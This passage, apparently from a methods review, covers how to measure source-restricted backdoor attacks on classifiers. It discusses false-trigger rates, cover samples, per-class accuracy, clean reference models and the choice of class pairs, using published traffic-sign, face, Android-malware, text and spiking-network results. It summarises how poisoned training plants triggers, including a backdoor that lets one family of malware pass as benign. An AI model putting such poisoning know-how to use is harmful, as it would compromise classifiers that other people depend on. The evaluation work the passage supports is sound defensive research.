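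How to read the better-known results of Tang and colleagues depends on the same distinction. After the runs without cover samples, they kept triggered source-class images at 2% of the training data and varied cover samples from 0.1% to 1%. They report a "misclassification rate" for triggered images from outside the source class. Five of their ten settings appear below, with the clean error of the same models.

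| Cover samples, share of training data | Source success | Misclassified outside the source class | Clean error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 8.2 points |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 4.5 points |
| 0.5% | 96.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 2.5 points |
| 0.7% | 97.5% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 1.3 points |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 1.2 points |

Source success stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% across all ten settings, without the visible drop that Wang and colleagues found. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, though the traffic-sign attack used hundreds of poisoned images and the face attack only tens.

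It is unclear from the text whether "misclassified" means "given the target label" or "given any wrong label". If it means the target label, nearly all of the final 4.7% is false triggering, because the 3.5% clean error spread evenly over 42 wrong labels would put less than 0.1% on any one label. If it means any wrong label, ordinary errors account for most of the 4.7%, and the trigger adds only about 1.2 points (4.7 − 3.5). This subtraction is rough, since the clean error covers all classes and the trigger may correct some mistakes, but the estimated false-triggering rate still differs by a factor of almost four between the two readings.

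The two readings also give different estimates of how much the cover samples helped. From the smallest to the largest amount of cover samples, false triggering fell by a factor of about 2.6 on the target-label reading and about 7 on the any-error reading.

Tang and colleagues define their misclassification rates by the target label in their experiments without cover samples, which suggests the same meaning here. But the rate stops falling a little above the clean error, as the any-error rate does for the face recogniser, which suggests that it counts all errors. Anyone who cites the 4.7% should probably call it a misclassification rate, not an FTR.

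Under the target-label reading, "outside the source class" could include the target class. Its correctly labelled images would then add as much as 2.4 points to the rate if the 43 classes were equal in size.

### Classes with and without cover samples

The evaluator should report false-trigger rates separately for classes that supplied cover samples and classes that the model never saw with the trigger. A low rate on the second group shows that the model has learned to restrict the trigger to the source class, while a low rate on the first shows only that it learned what its training data contained.

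The larger the share of non-source classes with cover samples, the more a combined average can understate false triggering on the rest. Tang and colleagues took cover samples from two classes when they tested existing defences on GTSRB, which left 39 of the 41 non-source classes without any. Even if the trigger never worked on the two cover classes, a combined rate of 4.7% would mean only 4.9% on the others. On CIFAR-10 they used three cover classes, which left five of the eight non-source classes without cover samples. A combined rate of 5% could then mean 8% on those five.

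The face-recognition results are fairly reassuring on this point. Ten cover samples can come from at most ten people, so most of the people included in the 1.7% average had never appeared in training with the trigger. But with 58 non-source people and equal numbers of images for each, an average of 1.7% means one person's rate could still be as high as 58 × 1.7%, or nearly 99%.

An outside evaluator often won't know which classes supplied cover samples. If false-trigger rates are near zero for some classes and clearly higher for the rest, the classes with low rates may be the ones that did, but the same pattern can occur because some classes resemble the source more than others.

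Inputs that belong to no class, such as random images, need a separate test and baseline. They have no correct label, so an any-error rate is meaningless and the evaluator can count only how often the classifier outputs the target label. The classifier must still choose a label for each image, and it may favour the target class even without a trigger. The evaluator should therefore run the same images with and without the trigger and compare the two rates.

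Tang and colleagues report trigger-only results only for models trained without cover samples. For models trained with cover samples, they measured low misclassification rates on images of real traffic signs, so it would be risky to assume that these models also ignore the trigger on a blank wall or an advertisement.

### Restrictions narrower than a class

An attacker may want to redirect only part of a class. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, using a classifier that labels Android apps as malicious or benign. The attacker is a malware author who wants the trigger to make their own malware pass as benign and has no reason to protect anyone else's. The source is one family of related malware, and the classifier should still label apps from every other family as malicious when they carry the trigger.

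A backdoor in a classifier with only two classes, benign and malicious, can't be restricted by source class, but it can be restricted to one malware family. Testing that restriction requires family labels, which the classifier itself doesn't use. There are no non-source classes here, because the protected family and the rest of the malware share the true class "malicious". The equivalent of the FTR is the share of triggered apps from other malware families that the model classifies as benign.

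The dataset had 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malware samples from 400 families. Yang and colleagues chose ten families at random, built a backdoor for each, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Protected family | Samples | Success on protected family | Success on all other malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 97.7% | 18.3% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Adwo | 60 | 81.0% | 28.2% |
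| Youmi | 65 | 80.0% | 47.6% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Anydown | 188 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Revmob | 631 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

The trigger always worked better on the protected family than on other malware, but the restriction is far weaker than in the traffic-sign and face experiments. For three families, the trigger also let through half or more of the malware from other families. The success rate on the protected family is a poor predictor of this false triggering. Tencentprotect and Anydown have nearly equal success rates, 95.4% and 95.9%, but their rates on other malware are 50.0% and 14.0%.

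Resemblance again appears to be the cause. Yang and colleagues found that the common features of Cussul and Tencentprotect are also common in other malware. They then used logistic regression to separate each of four families from the rest. The error was 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0088 for Tencentprotect, against 0.0006 for Mobisec and 0.0010 for Leadbolt. This error doesn't fully predict false triggering, since Mobisec was the easiest to separate but had a higher false-trigger rate on other malware than Leadbolt. Four families are also too few to establish a rule. Still, the results suggest including the source's closest relatives among the negative test inputs, because a random sample may contain very few of them.

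Yang and colleagues tested triggered benign apps separately, and the classifier labeled at most 0.09% of them malicious. This is a useful check on the target class, but pooling it with the malware results would be a mistake because benign apps outnumber malware by about nine to one. For Cussul, the pooled error rate on triggered apps outside the protected family would be roughly 6.5%, compared with 66.3% for the malware alone.

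A single rate for "all other malware" has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. The 13 largest families make up 80% of the malware, so the trigger could work on every sample of a small family without changing the rate much. Separate rates for at least the larger families and those most similar to the protected one would be more informative.

Two further details affect how these figures compare with an ordinary FTR. Yang and colleagues counted only samples that a model without the backdoor classified correctly, so malware that would have passed as benign anyway did not count as a success. They also repeated the test for three families with triggers inserted in real app code, where the inserted code can switch on extra features. Success on other malware fell from 23.4% to 13.3% for Mobisec, from 8.7% to 4.1% for Leadbolt and from 50.0% to 41.8% for Tencentprotect. Success on the protected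 family also fell for all three, by 13.6 points for Leadbolt. An evaluator should test the trigger in the form an attacker would use, because an idealised version can give different results for both the protected family and other malware.

Whether 50% or 66% is too high depends on what the restriction is for. Yang and colleagues argue that these rates aren't a failure, because the strongest detector they tried did little better than chance against the Tencentprotect backdoor and also missed the Cussul one. This supports the claim that the backdoor is hard to detect, but not that it protects only one author's malware.

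### Accidental activation by people and objects

Digital triggers are exact patterns that rarely appear by chance, but physical triggers such as sunglasses can activate a backdoor accidentally because other people own them and many objects look like them. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested both causes of accidental activation on a face recogniser for ten volunteers. They took 8,104 of their 21,238 photographs specifically for these tests.

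Their "suspicion rate" is measured on people other than the source who wear the real trigger, and it corresponds to the FTR. Their "false positive rate", a term that has other meanings elsewhere, is measured on the source person wearing an object that only resembles the trigger. These images don't carry the trigger, so they don't appear in a triggered confusion matrix. This false positive rate tests whether the backdoor is specific to the trigger object, while the FTR tests whether it is specific to the source.

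The attack left no visible trigger in the training images. Dao and colleagues also tried a version with "repel terms". While the attack is being prepared, these terms penalise it if the classification of other people wearing the trigger shifts towards the target label.

| Trigger | Version | Source success | Other people with the trigger | Source person with a look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | Original | 98.7% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
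| Fake beard | With repel terms | 98.7% | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| Sunglasses | Original | 97.5% | 13.9% | 0.7% |
| Sunglasses | With repel terms | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

In the two original attacks, half of the look-alike images set off the fake-beard backdoor, but almost none set off the sunglasses backdoor. This difference doesn't show up in the success rates or the rates of false triggering by other people, which are similar for both attacks. The repel terms considerably reduced false triggering by other people but left the look-alike results nearly unchanged, so a backdoor can evidently be restricted to one person and still be set off by similar objects.

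Each recogniser had eight people who were neither source nor target. If each person had the same number of photographs, a rate of 12.5%, or one eighth, could mean that the trigger always worked on one of them and never on the others. It could equally mean that the trigger occasionally worked on all eight. These cases are very different for the people involved, and only per-person rates would distinguish them.

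Dao and colleagues consider false triggering by other people the more important problem, since an innocent person who is misidentified may report it. They add that an attacker can't anticipate every object that might resemble the trigger. Their ranking makes sense for a face recogniser, where the source person is the attacker or an accomplice and can avoid look-alikes. It makes less sense for traffic signs. If the source class is "stop sign", nobody controls which stickers end up on the signs, so look-alikes on source-class inputs could matter as much as the real trigger on other classes.

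There is no fixed set of objects that look like a trigger, so the false-trigger rate on look-alikes depends on which objects the evaluator chooses. The evaluator should list them, report a rate for each, and include some that differ from the trigger in only one respect, such as sunglasses of the same shape in another colour.

Tests that use physical objects as triggers also need a baseline from a model without a backdoor. For one pair of volunteers, Dao and colleagues found that 26.21% of the source person's photographs with sunglasses received the target label even with no trigger images in the training data. They suspect that the target person's ordinary eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses. Their table of accidental activations has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 50.8% for fake-beard look-alikes comes from the backdoor and how much from the difficulty of recognising a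 partly covered face.

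## Checking clean accuracy by class and allowing for ordinary errors

Riaz and Yu note that researchers commonly judge a backdoor by accuracy on clean inputs and the ASR. They usually average clean accuracy over all classes. This is a weak test of a source-restricted backdoor, because accuracy is most likely to drop in the few classes that the poisoned training data treats differently from the rest.

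### How an average hides damage to one class

Suppose someone trains a second model for the ten-class example, with the same architecture and the same data but no poisoned samples. The clean model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 class 3 images and 8,400 of the other 9,000, for an overall accuracy of 93.0%. The backdoored model correctly classifies 860 of the class 3 images and 8,400 of the others, for an overall accuracy of 92.6%. Its accuracy on the source class is 86% instead of 90%, but its overall accuracy is only 0.4 points lower, a difference most readers would attribute to chance.

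If w is a class's share of the test inputs and d is the change in accuracy on that class, then

Change in overall accuracy = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

With K equally sized classes, every w is 1/K, so the average divides a drop in one class's accuracy by K. A 4-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points with ten classes, 0.09 points with 43 and 0.004 points with a thousand. If accuracy on other classes rose, accuracy on that class may have fallen by more than K times the overall drop.

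When Gu and colleagues retrained part of their backdoored US road-sign network on Swedish signs, its average clean accuracy was 74.9%, against 72.7% for a Swedish network they built from an honestly trained one. But the backdoored network was less accurate on prohibitory signs (85.8% against 89.7%) and warning signs (63.5% against 68.1%). It was 13.7 points more accurate on mandatory signs, which helped to hide both losses in the average.

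When classes differ in size, a 4-point drop costs 2 points overall if half the test images belong to the source class, and 0.04 points if only 1% do. The clean results for the US signs show unequal weights at work:

| Class | Role | Honest network | Yellow square backdoor | Bomb backdoor | Flower backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Source | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed limit | Target | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
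| Warning | Non-source | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

All four averages in the last row fit a weighted mean of the three rows above, with weights of roughly 30% for stop signs, 22% for speed-limit signs and 47% for warning signs. With those weights, the 12-point drop on speed-limit signs under the bomb backdoor lowers the average by only about 2.7 points. The flower backdoor has a slightly better average than the honest network, even though its accuracy on speed-limit signs is 3.6 points lower. Gu and colleagues expected these averages to pass validation, but a buyer who checked each class against an honest network would have had reason to look more closely at the bomb version.

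Imbalance in the training data causes a separate problem, because models tend to do worse on classes they have rarely seen. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* reports clean accuracy separately for common, medium and rare classes. In one comparison on ten image classes, two attacked models both scored 91.33% on the common classes, but one scored 47.00% on the rare classes and the other 36.50%. Their overall accuracies were 67.20% and 63.20%, which is consistent with a test set that has the same number of images in each class. On a test set as imbalanced as the training data, their overall accuracies would have been nearly the same. The comparison doesn't include a cleanly trained model, so we can't tell how much of the weakness on rare classes comes from the attacks.

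Some papers report a minimum clean accuracy across classes instead of a figure for each class. Barni and colleagues, for example, report clean accuracy above 95% for every class of traffic sign. This rules out a collapse in any class, but a class could still have dropped from 99% to 95.1%.

### Recall and precision for the target class

Accuracy on a single class is also called recall. For the target class, recall is the share of clean target-class inputs that receive the target label. Precision is the share of clean inputs given the target label that belong to the target class. If the rows of the clean confusion matrix are true classes and the columns are predicted classes, recall is calculated from the target row and precision from the target column.

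A drop in recall means that the model has become less likely to give the target label to images of the target class when the trigger is absent. Clean-label attacks risk this because they alter training images of the target class and leave the labels correct, so the model may learn to identify the class partly by the trigger. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports accuracy on the target class next to overall accuracy to check the attack's effect on the target label. Recall can also fall in attacks that change labels. Gu and colleagues poisoned their data with relabelled stop signs and left the speed-limit images alone, yet recall on speed-limit signs fell for all three triggers, for reasons that are unclear.

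A drop in precision means that the model is giving more clean inputs from other classes the target label. This would happen if the model had learned to give some source images the target label even without the trigger, or if ordinary images contained something like the trigger. Suppose the cleanly trained model in the example labels 960 of the 1,000 class 7 images correctly and also gives label 7 to 50 images from other classes. Its recall is 96.0% and its precision is 960/1,010, or 95.0%. If a backdoor caused the model to give label 7 to another 40 clean source images, precision would fall to 91.4% and recall would stay at 96.0%.

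In the running example, the backdoored model newly misclassifies 40 clean source images. It gives label 7 to only 10 clean source images, so leakage explains at most 10 of these errors, and at least 30 of the images went to other classes. Those 30 or more errors lower source-class accuracy but may not change the target's recall or precision.

Precision also depends on how common the target class is. In the example, class 7 makes up 10% of the test set. If it made up 1% of real inputs and the error rates stayed the same, the cleanly trained model's precision would be about 64% instead of 95%. An evaluator should therefore compare the precision of two models only on the same test set.

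### The reference models

To interpret a success rate, compare it with the rates for the backdoored model without the trigger and a cleanly trained model with the trigger. The table below shows the share of source images that each model labels 7, with and without the trigger. The figures for the cleanly trained model are invented for illustration.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
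|---|---|---|
| Cleanly trained | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Backdoored | 1.0% | 97.0% |

The bottom row shows how much the trigger changes this model's predictions, whatever the cause. The right-hand column shows how much of that change depends on the poisoned training. If the cleanly trained model also scored 80% with the trigger, the pattern itself would cause most of the change, rather than the poisoned training.

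A trigger can also cause errors by covering part of the image. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs and showed them to the honestly trained network, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell the most, from 88.3% to 72.6%. These figures don't show which wrong labels the network assigned, but they show that some errors on triggered signs would occur without a backdoor.

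The Swedish networks show that results from the backdoored model alone can be misleading. With the trigger, its accuracy fell by 22.6 points on warning signs and 22.3 points on mandatory signs, while the honestly built network lost 17.3 and 4.8 points. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the loss on mandatory signs, but most of the loss on warning signs would have occurred without it.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) appears to include the right comparison for a targeted attack. Its traffic-sign results list one pair of numbers for the backdoored model and another for a clean one. If the second number in each pair is the share of triggered source images that received the target label, the clean model classified 0% of triggered stop signs as "speed limit" and 2.05% of triggered warning signs as "stop", compared with 92.59%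 and 98.89% for the backdoored models. Almost all of the attacks' success would then come from the backdoor.

### Triggers that work on clean models

Some triggers push inputs towards the target class even in a clean model. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls these positive triggers. Neutral triggers don't affect a clean model's predictions, and negative triggers push inputs away from the target class.

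Their positive triggers are adversarial perturbations, faint changes to an image computed using a trained network to favour a chosen label. They tested each kind of trigger in an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10. The clean model in the test was separate from the network used to compute the triggers.

| Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74.82% | 99.91% | 25.09 points |
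| Neutral, fixed patch from *BadNets* | 0.52% | 99.87% | 99.35 points |
| Neutral, generated by the Marksman attack | 0.63% | 32.77% | 32.14 points |
| Negative | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

The positive trigger and the fixed patch have almost identical success rates on the backdoored models. But on a clean model, the positive trigger redirected three quarters of the inputs, while the patch redirected about one in two hundred. An evaluator who tested only the backdoored models would conclude that both backdoors had about the same effect.

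For a source-restricted backdoor, a positive trigger could inflate the false-trigger rate as well as the ASR, since its pull towards the target doesn't depend on the payload. This is a prediction, because Huang and colleagues didn't test source-restricted attacks. An easy precaution is to run the cleanly trained model on every row of the triggered confusion matrix, not just the source row. In the running example, 26% of triggered class 5 images receive label 7. If the cleanly trained model gave that label to 20% of them, the pattern would explain most of the false triggering better than the backdoor would.

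The choice of clean model also affects the comparison. In another test, Huang and colleagues generated positive triggers with four different networks and tried them on the same type of classifier. Success on the clean classifier ranged from 40.89% for triggers from an EfficientNet-B0 to 75.52% for triggers from a network with the classifier's own architecture. A reference model that differs from the one under test might therefore respond much less to the pattern and make the backdoor look stronger than it is. The safest reference has the same architecture and training data as the model under test, without the poisoned samples.

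Text attacks often have high reference rates because the trigger can be a rewriting of the whole sentence. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, examined an attack that rewrites sentences in a style such as poetry or the Bible. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with positive and negative labels, clean models gave the rewritten test sentences the target label in 79% to 85% of cases, and backdoored models did so in 90% to 98%. For a simpler attack that inserts fixed trigger words, the rates were 8.92% on a clean model and 100% on a backdoored one.

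Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high clean rates. Rewriting can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, and their detector classed 21.1% of the poetry-style test sentences that way. Rewriting can also change the meaning, so that a negative review becomes positive. The target label is then correct, and only someone who reads the rewritten sentences will notice. Having only two classes raises the rates further, because every misclassified source-class review gets the target label.

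Even papers that test the trigger on both a clean and a backdoored model don't always allow a direct comparison. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) gives highest success rates of 45.65% on the clean model and 98.98% on the backdoored one. These maxima may come from different settings, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily measure the effect of any one backdoor.

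### Three corrections for ordinary errors

Evaluators have three common ways to keep ordinary mistakes out of the ASR. In the running example, the backdoored model gives the target label to 970 of the 1,000 triggered source images. Without the trigger, it gives that label to 10 of them, classifies 860 correctly and assigns 130 to other wrong classes. Of the 860, 845 switch to the target label when the trigger is added. The table assumes that the 10 images already labelled 7 keep that label.

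| Correction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970 / 1,000 | 97.0% |
| Drop images that already had the target label | 960 / 990 | 97.0% |
| Keep only images that were correct when clean | 845 / 860 | 98.3% |
| Subtract the rate without the trigger | 97.0% − 1.0% | 96.0 points |

If the evaluator drops images that the model already classified as the target without the trigger, the score is the fraction of the remaining images that the trigger moves to the target. A trigger that does nothing scores zero, as it should. But the score doesn't show how many images the evaluator dropped. A model that sends 30% of clean source images to the target could score the same as one that sends 1%, although the first has a serious fault even without the trigger.

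Keeping only correctly classified images shows how often the trigger turns a right answer into the attacker's answer. The owner of a working classifier probably cares most about this rate, but the filter hides damage to clean accuracy. If a backdoor made the model misclassify half of the clean source-class images, the rate would describe only the other half. The filter also leaves out harder images. In the example, the trigger moved 115 of the 130 images that already had a wrong label other than the target into the target class (88.5%), almost ten points below the rate for correctly classified images.

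The filter also selects different images for each model, which makes the models harder to compare. Choosing the samples with a clean model, as Yang and colleagues did for Android malware, means every backdoored model is tested on the same inputs, although it may misclassify some of them even without the trigger.

Subtraction measures how much more often the target label appears than under a reference condition. The reference can be the same model without the trigger, as in the table, or a cleanly trained model with the trigger. Shen and colleagues used the cleanly trained model and called the result the attack success rate difference (ASRD). Only this version accounts for positive triggers. Dropping and filtering both compare clean and triggered inputs on a single model, so an image that a positive trigger redirects passes both tests whether or not the model has a backdoor.

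Subtracting the clean model's rate limits how high a backdoor can score. If a clean model already scores 80%, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. In Huang and colleagues' results, the positive trigger redirects nearly every input and Marksman only a third, yet the positive trigger adds 25.09 points, out of a possible 25.18, and Marksman adds 32.14. One of Shen and colleagues' style attacks raised the rate from 80.03% to 97.79%, a gain of 17.76 points out of a possible 19.97. They take small differences as a sign that the attack is weak as a backdoor, but a strong backdoor can also produce a small difference when the clean model's rate is high. Their formula takes the absolute value, so a poisoned model that responds less to the trigger than a clean one still gets a positive score. Publishing both models' rates avoids these problems.

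With only two classes, dropping and filtering are the same operation, because a misclassified clean source input must already receive the target label. The filters in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* had recalls of 92.9% and 94.9% on clean mail. If those figures refer to spam, as is usual, 7.1% and 5.1% of spam without a trigger already passed as legitimate. The reported success rates of 100% and 99.36% would then exceed these rates by about 93 and 94 percentage points.

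A correction has to apply to both halves of the fraction. The quantization backdoors of Wang, Zhang and colleagues show what happens otherwise. Their success counts seem to leave out images that the model misclassified before quantization, but the total doesn't, so the ASR can't rise above clean accuracy on the images counted. For four architectures on TinyImageNet, with the same target class, the reported figures are:

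| Architecture | Accuracy before quantization | ASR | ASR divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.16% | 56.38% | 96.9% |
| VGG | 68.76% | 68.67% | 99.9% |
| ResNet | 75.57% | 75.48% | 99.9% |
| ViT | 77.71% | 77.64% | 99.9% |

The last column shows that the backdoor worked on nearly every image in all four cases, so the ASR mostly reflects each model's ordinary accuracy. This would explain why Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe higher success rates in better models. They suggest instead that stronger models may be more vulnerable because of their complex structures.

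*Fine-Pruning* tests a road-sign backdoor meant to cause any wrong label. It defines the attack's success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it. If the trigger never corrects a mistake, this is the share of correctly classified images that become wrong. The network had 85% clean accuracy and a success rate of 99.2%, so it classified only about 0.7% of triggered signs correctly. Because the formula doesn't measure how often the target label appears, it suits this attack but not a source-restricted backdoor.

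### Source accuracy in *T-Backdoor*

Miah and colleagues' source-restricted results, published in September 2026, show how much depends on a missing reference. They attacked spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses instead of continuous values. The inputs were recordings from an event camera, which registers brightness changes at each pixel. The triggers alter only a recording's timing. Latency delays it, Rate changes its playback speed and Jitter swaps pairs of frames.

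The test used CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, with classes 1, 2 and 3 as sources. Class 0 was the paper's default target. If the numbering follows the order in *A dynamic vision sensor object recognition model based on trainable event-driven convolution* (2024), the sources were cars, birds and cats, and the target was aircraft. The training data included cover samples from non-source classes.

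| Trigger | Overall clean accuracy | Source-class clean accuracy | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 67.1% | 49.67% | 83.67% | 28.00% |
| Rate | 68.2% | 54.00% | 79.00% | 41.33% |
| Jitter | 67.4% | 51.67% | 80.67% | 26.83% |

In all-to-one attacks on the same dataset, the three triggers reached between 98.78% and 100%. Miah and colleagues conclude that the training method needs further changes to produce a strong source-restricted attack. Their conclusion is fair because, with Rate, the trigger redirected about two in five recordings that it was supposed to leave alone.

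The percentages also indicate the likely denominators. *Spikingformer* (2023) describes a split of CIFAR10-DVS with 1,000 test samples, or 100 per class if the classes are equal. Every source percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 300, and every FTR to a whole number out of 600. Six hundred recordings would be six non-source classes, so Miah and colleagues seem to have correctly left the target class out of the FTR. Including it would make seven classes, and no whole number out of 700 rounds to the reported 41.33%.

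On these counts, the models classified only 149 to 162 of the 300 clean source recordings correctly, while accuracy on the other seven classes was about 74%. It is tempting to blame the backdoor for the gap. But the only clean baseline that Miah and colleagues give is an overall accuracy of 71.00%, with no figure for classes 1, 2 and 3, and very different explanations fit that number:

- The backdoor damaged only the source classes. The whole overall loss of 28 to 39 recordings then fell on them, which puts the clean model's source accuracy at about 63% and the damage at 9 to 13 points.
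- The source classes were hard from the start. If the clean model also scored about 50% on them, its accuracy on the other seven classes must have been about 80%, and the backdoor did all of its damage there.

Birds and cats are usually among the harder classes in the original CIFAR-10, so part of the gap probably existed before the attack. Some of the overall loss is also unrelated to restricting the source, since the all-to-one Latency model scored just 67.70%. The clean model's accuracy on three classes would largely show how much of the gap came from the attack.

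Low source accuracy also makes the ASR harder to interpret. With Latency, 251 source recordings received the target label, but the model had classified only 149 correctly without the trigger. At least 102 of the 251 successes therefore came from recordings that the model already misclassified.

| Trigger | Correct when clean | Given the target label with the trigger | Successes already wrong when clean, at least | Possible ASR on correctly classified recordings |
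|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 149 | 251 | 102 | 67% to 100% |
| Rate | 162 | 237 | 75 | 61% to 100% |
| Jitter | 155 | 242 | 87 | 63% to 100% |

Some of the recordings that the model misclassified without the trigger may already have been given the target label. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, these recordings would account for only 5 or 6 points of the ASR. They could account for much more if the model often mistakes birds for aircraft, and the clean confusion matrix would show whether it does.

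The same allowance lowers the false-trigger rates by about 3 points, so ordinary errors probably explain little of them. The changes that the triggers make to the recordings might explain more. Miah and colleagues don't report how often a clean model gives the target label to delayed, reordered or differently paced recordings, so part of the 41.33% for Rate could come from the change of speed rather than the backdoor.

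## Repeating the test across class pairs, training runs and samples

An attack's success rate can change with the source and target classes, the random elements of training and the images in the test set. A rate measured on one model with one class pair therefore describes that model, but is not enough evidence for a claim about the attack method.

### Why one pair is weak evidence

A trigger is probably more likely to succeed when the source class resembles the target class. A photograph of a car already has some of the features of a truck, so a small change is enough to get it misclassified as one. Resemblance may also increase false triggering, as Xiang and colleagues suggested for their car-to-truck backdoors. An attack tested on a pair of similar classes could therefore look both stronger and less selective than it would on most other pairs.

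There is little direct evidence for this. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran two earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, first with randomly chosen classes and then with the class pair used in each original paper. Their "target" is the image to be misclassified, so its class is what backdoor papers usually call the source.

| Attack | Original pair | Success on original pair | Success on random pairs |
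|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | Airplane to frog | 80% ± 4.00 | 92% ± 2.71 |
| Convex Polytope | Frog to ship | 83% ± 3.76 | 88% ± 3.25 |

The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would typically change if someone repeated the whole experiment. The 12-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but the 5-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues call success "highly class pair dependent", a strong conclusion to draw from two comparisons. Both attacks target a single image and use no trigger, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

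### Two studies of all 90 pairs

A classifier with K classes has K(K − 1) ordered pairs of source and target. The order matters because redirecting 3s to 7 is a different task from redirecting 7s to 3. Ten classes give 90 pairs, 43 give 1,806 and a thousand give 999,000.

Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs on MNIST, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The highest error on triggered images was 0.09%, for 1s relabelled as 5s. If they used the standard test set, which has 1,135 images of the digit 1, that is one image. The other digits have fewer images, so one error on any of them would give a higher rate, close to 0.1%. Only one of about 90,000 triggered images would therefore have failed to get the attacker's label.

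These results are nearly as consistent as they could be, but they have two limits. In some cases they had to change the training settings to make training converge. An attacker who controls training can do the same, but the results don't show how often one fixed set of training settings would work. They also give no results for the trigger on the other eight digits. They mention ruling out false positives, but only in the sense that the corner where the pixel goes is dark in every clean image. They describe no cover samples, so the pixel may well have redirected other digits too. In Tang and colleagues' runs without cover samples, the trigger redirected about half of the non-source traffic signs.

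*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* repeats the test on 90 class pairs from MNIST and 90 from CIFAR-10, using a fainter trigger: a string of text hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values. The trigger is meant to work on only one source class, but the test again includes only triggered images from that class, so the results can't confirm that the trigger fails on others.

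The worst MNIST pair, 2 relabelled as 6, had a success rate of 68.22%. The paper's text gives the pair in that order, but the coordinate next to it is (6, 2), which would mean 6 relabelled as 2 under the paper's own convention for rows and columns. The text is correct, because 704 successes out of the test set's 1,032 images of the digit 2 give 68.22%, while no whole number of successes out of its 958 images of the digit 6 rounds to that rate.

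For 4s relabelled as 7s, the same paper reports 98.17%. Testing only that pair would have given a figure 30 points higher than testing only 2s relabelled as 6s. The paper suggests that the trigger works less well when the two classes are further apart in the model, but it doesn't measure that distance. It also seems to report results from one trained model per pair, in which case 2 to 6 could be a hard pair or an unlucky run.

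The CIFAR-10 results appear as a surface plot, so readers can see that success was generally high but can't read off individual rates. The GTSRB results cover just three of the 1,806 class pairs.

### Choosing pairs in advance

Testing every class pair is rarely practical beyond ten classes, because each pair needs its own poisoned model. The simplest alternative is to draw pairs at random before training any models and publish the list with the random seed that produced it.

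A slightly better method is to put the classes in random order and attack from each class to the next, and from the last to the first. Ten classes then need ten models instead of 90, and every class serves once as a source and once as a target. Drawing pairs at random can leave out some classes and repeat others.

Any small sample can miss rare failures. If the attack fails on five of the 90 pairs, ten pairs drawn at random will miss all five 55% of the time. It is therefore worth adding a few pairs that seem likely to be extreme, such as those that a clean model confuses most and least often. Their results belong in a separate row because they would make the average unrepresentative.

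A comparison of attacks should test them all on the same class pairs. Schwarzschild and colleagues fix the random assignment in their benchmark so that no method can score higher by drawing easier classes.

Choosing class pairs after seeing the results is much worse than choosing too few. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack with an average success rate of 85.27% on CIFAR-10, with most trials above 95%. Anyone who tried three random pairs and published the best result would therefore report more than 95% at least seven times in eight. The published number would be accurate, but readers would overestimate the attack's average success rate by about ten points or more.

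The same problem arises if the evaluator drops class pairs because the backdoor failed on them. Those failures are results and should count in the average.

### Three kinds of variation

Repeated tests of the same attack differ for three main reasons:

- **Test images.** Another sample of images from the same class would give a slightly different rate, even with the same model.
- **Training runs.** Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same poisoned dataset produce different models. If the attacker picks training images to poison at random, that adds to the variation.
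- **Class pairs.** Some combinations of source and target are harder than others.

Suppose an evaluator tests P pairs, trains R models for each, and uses n fresh test images for each model. If s² stands for the variance from each cause, then roughly

(Standard error of the average)² = s²(pairs)/P + s²(runs)/(P × R) + s²(images)/(P × R × n)

Increasing n, the number of test images, reduces only the last term. More runs per pair reduce the last two terms, and more pairs reduce all three. Evaluators usually reuse the same test images for every run of a pair, so extra runs reduce the last term less than the formula implies.

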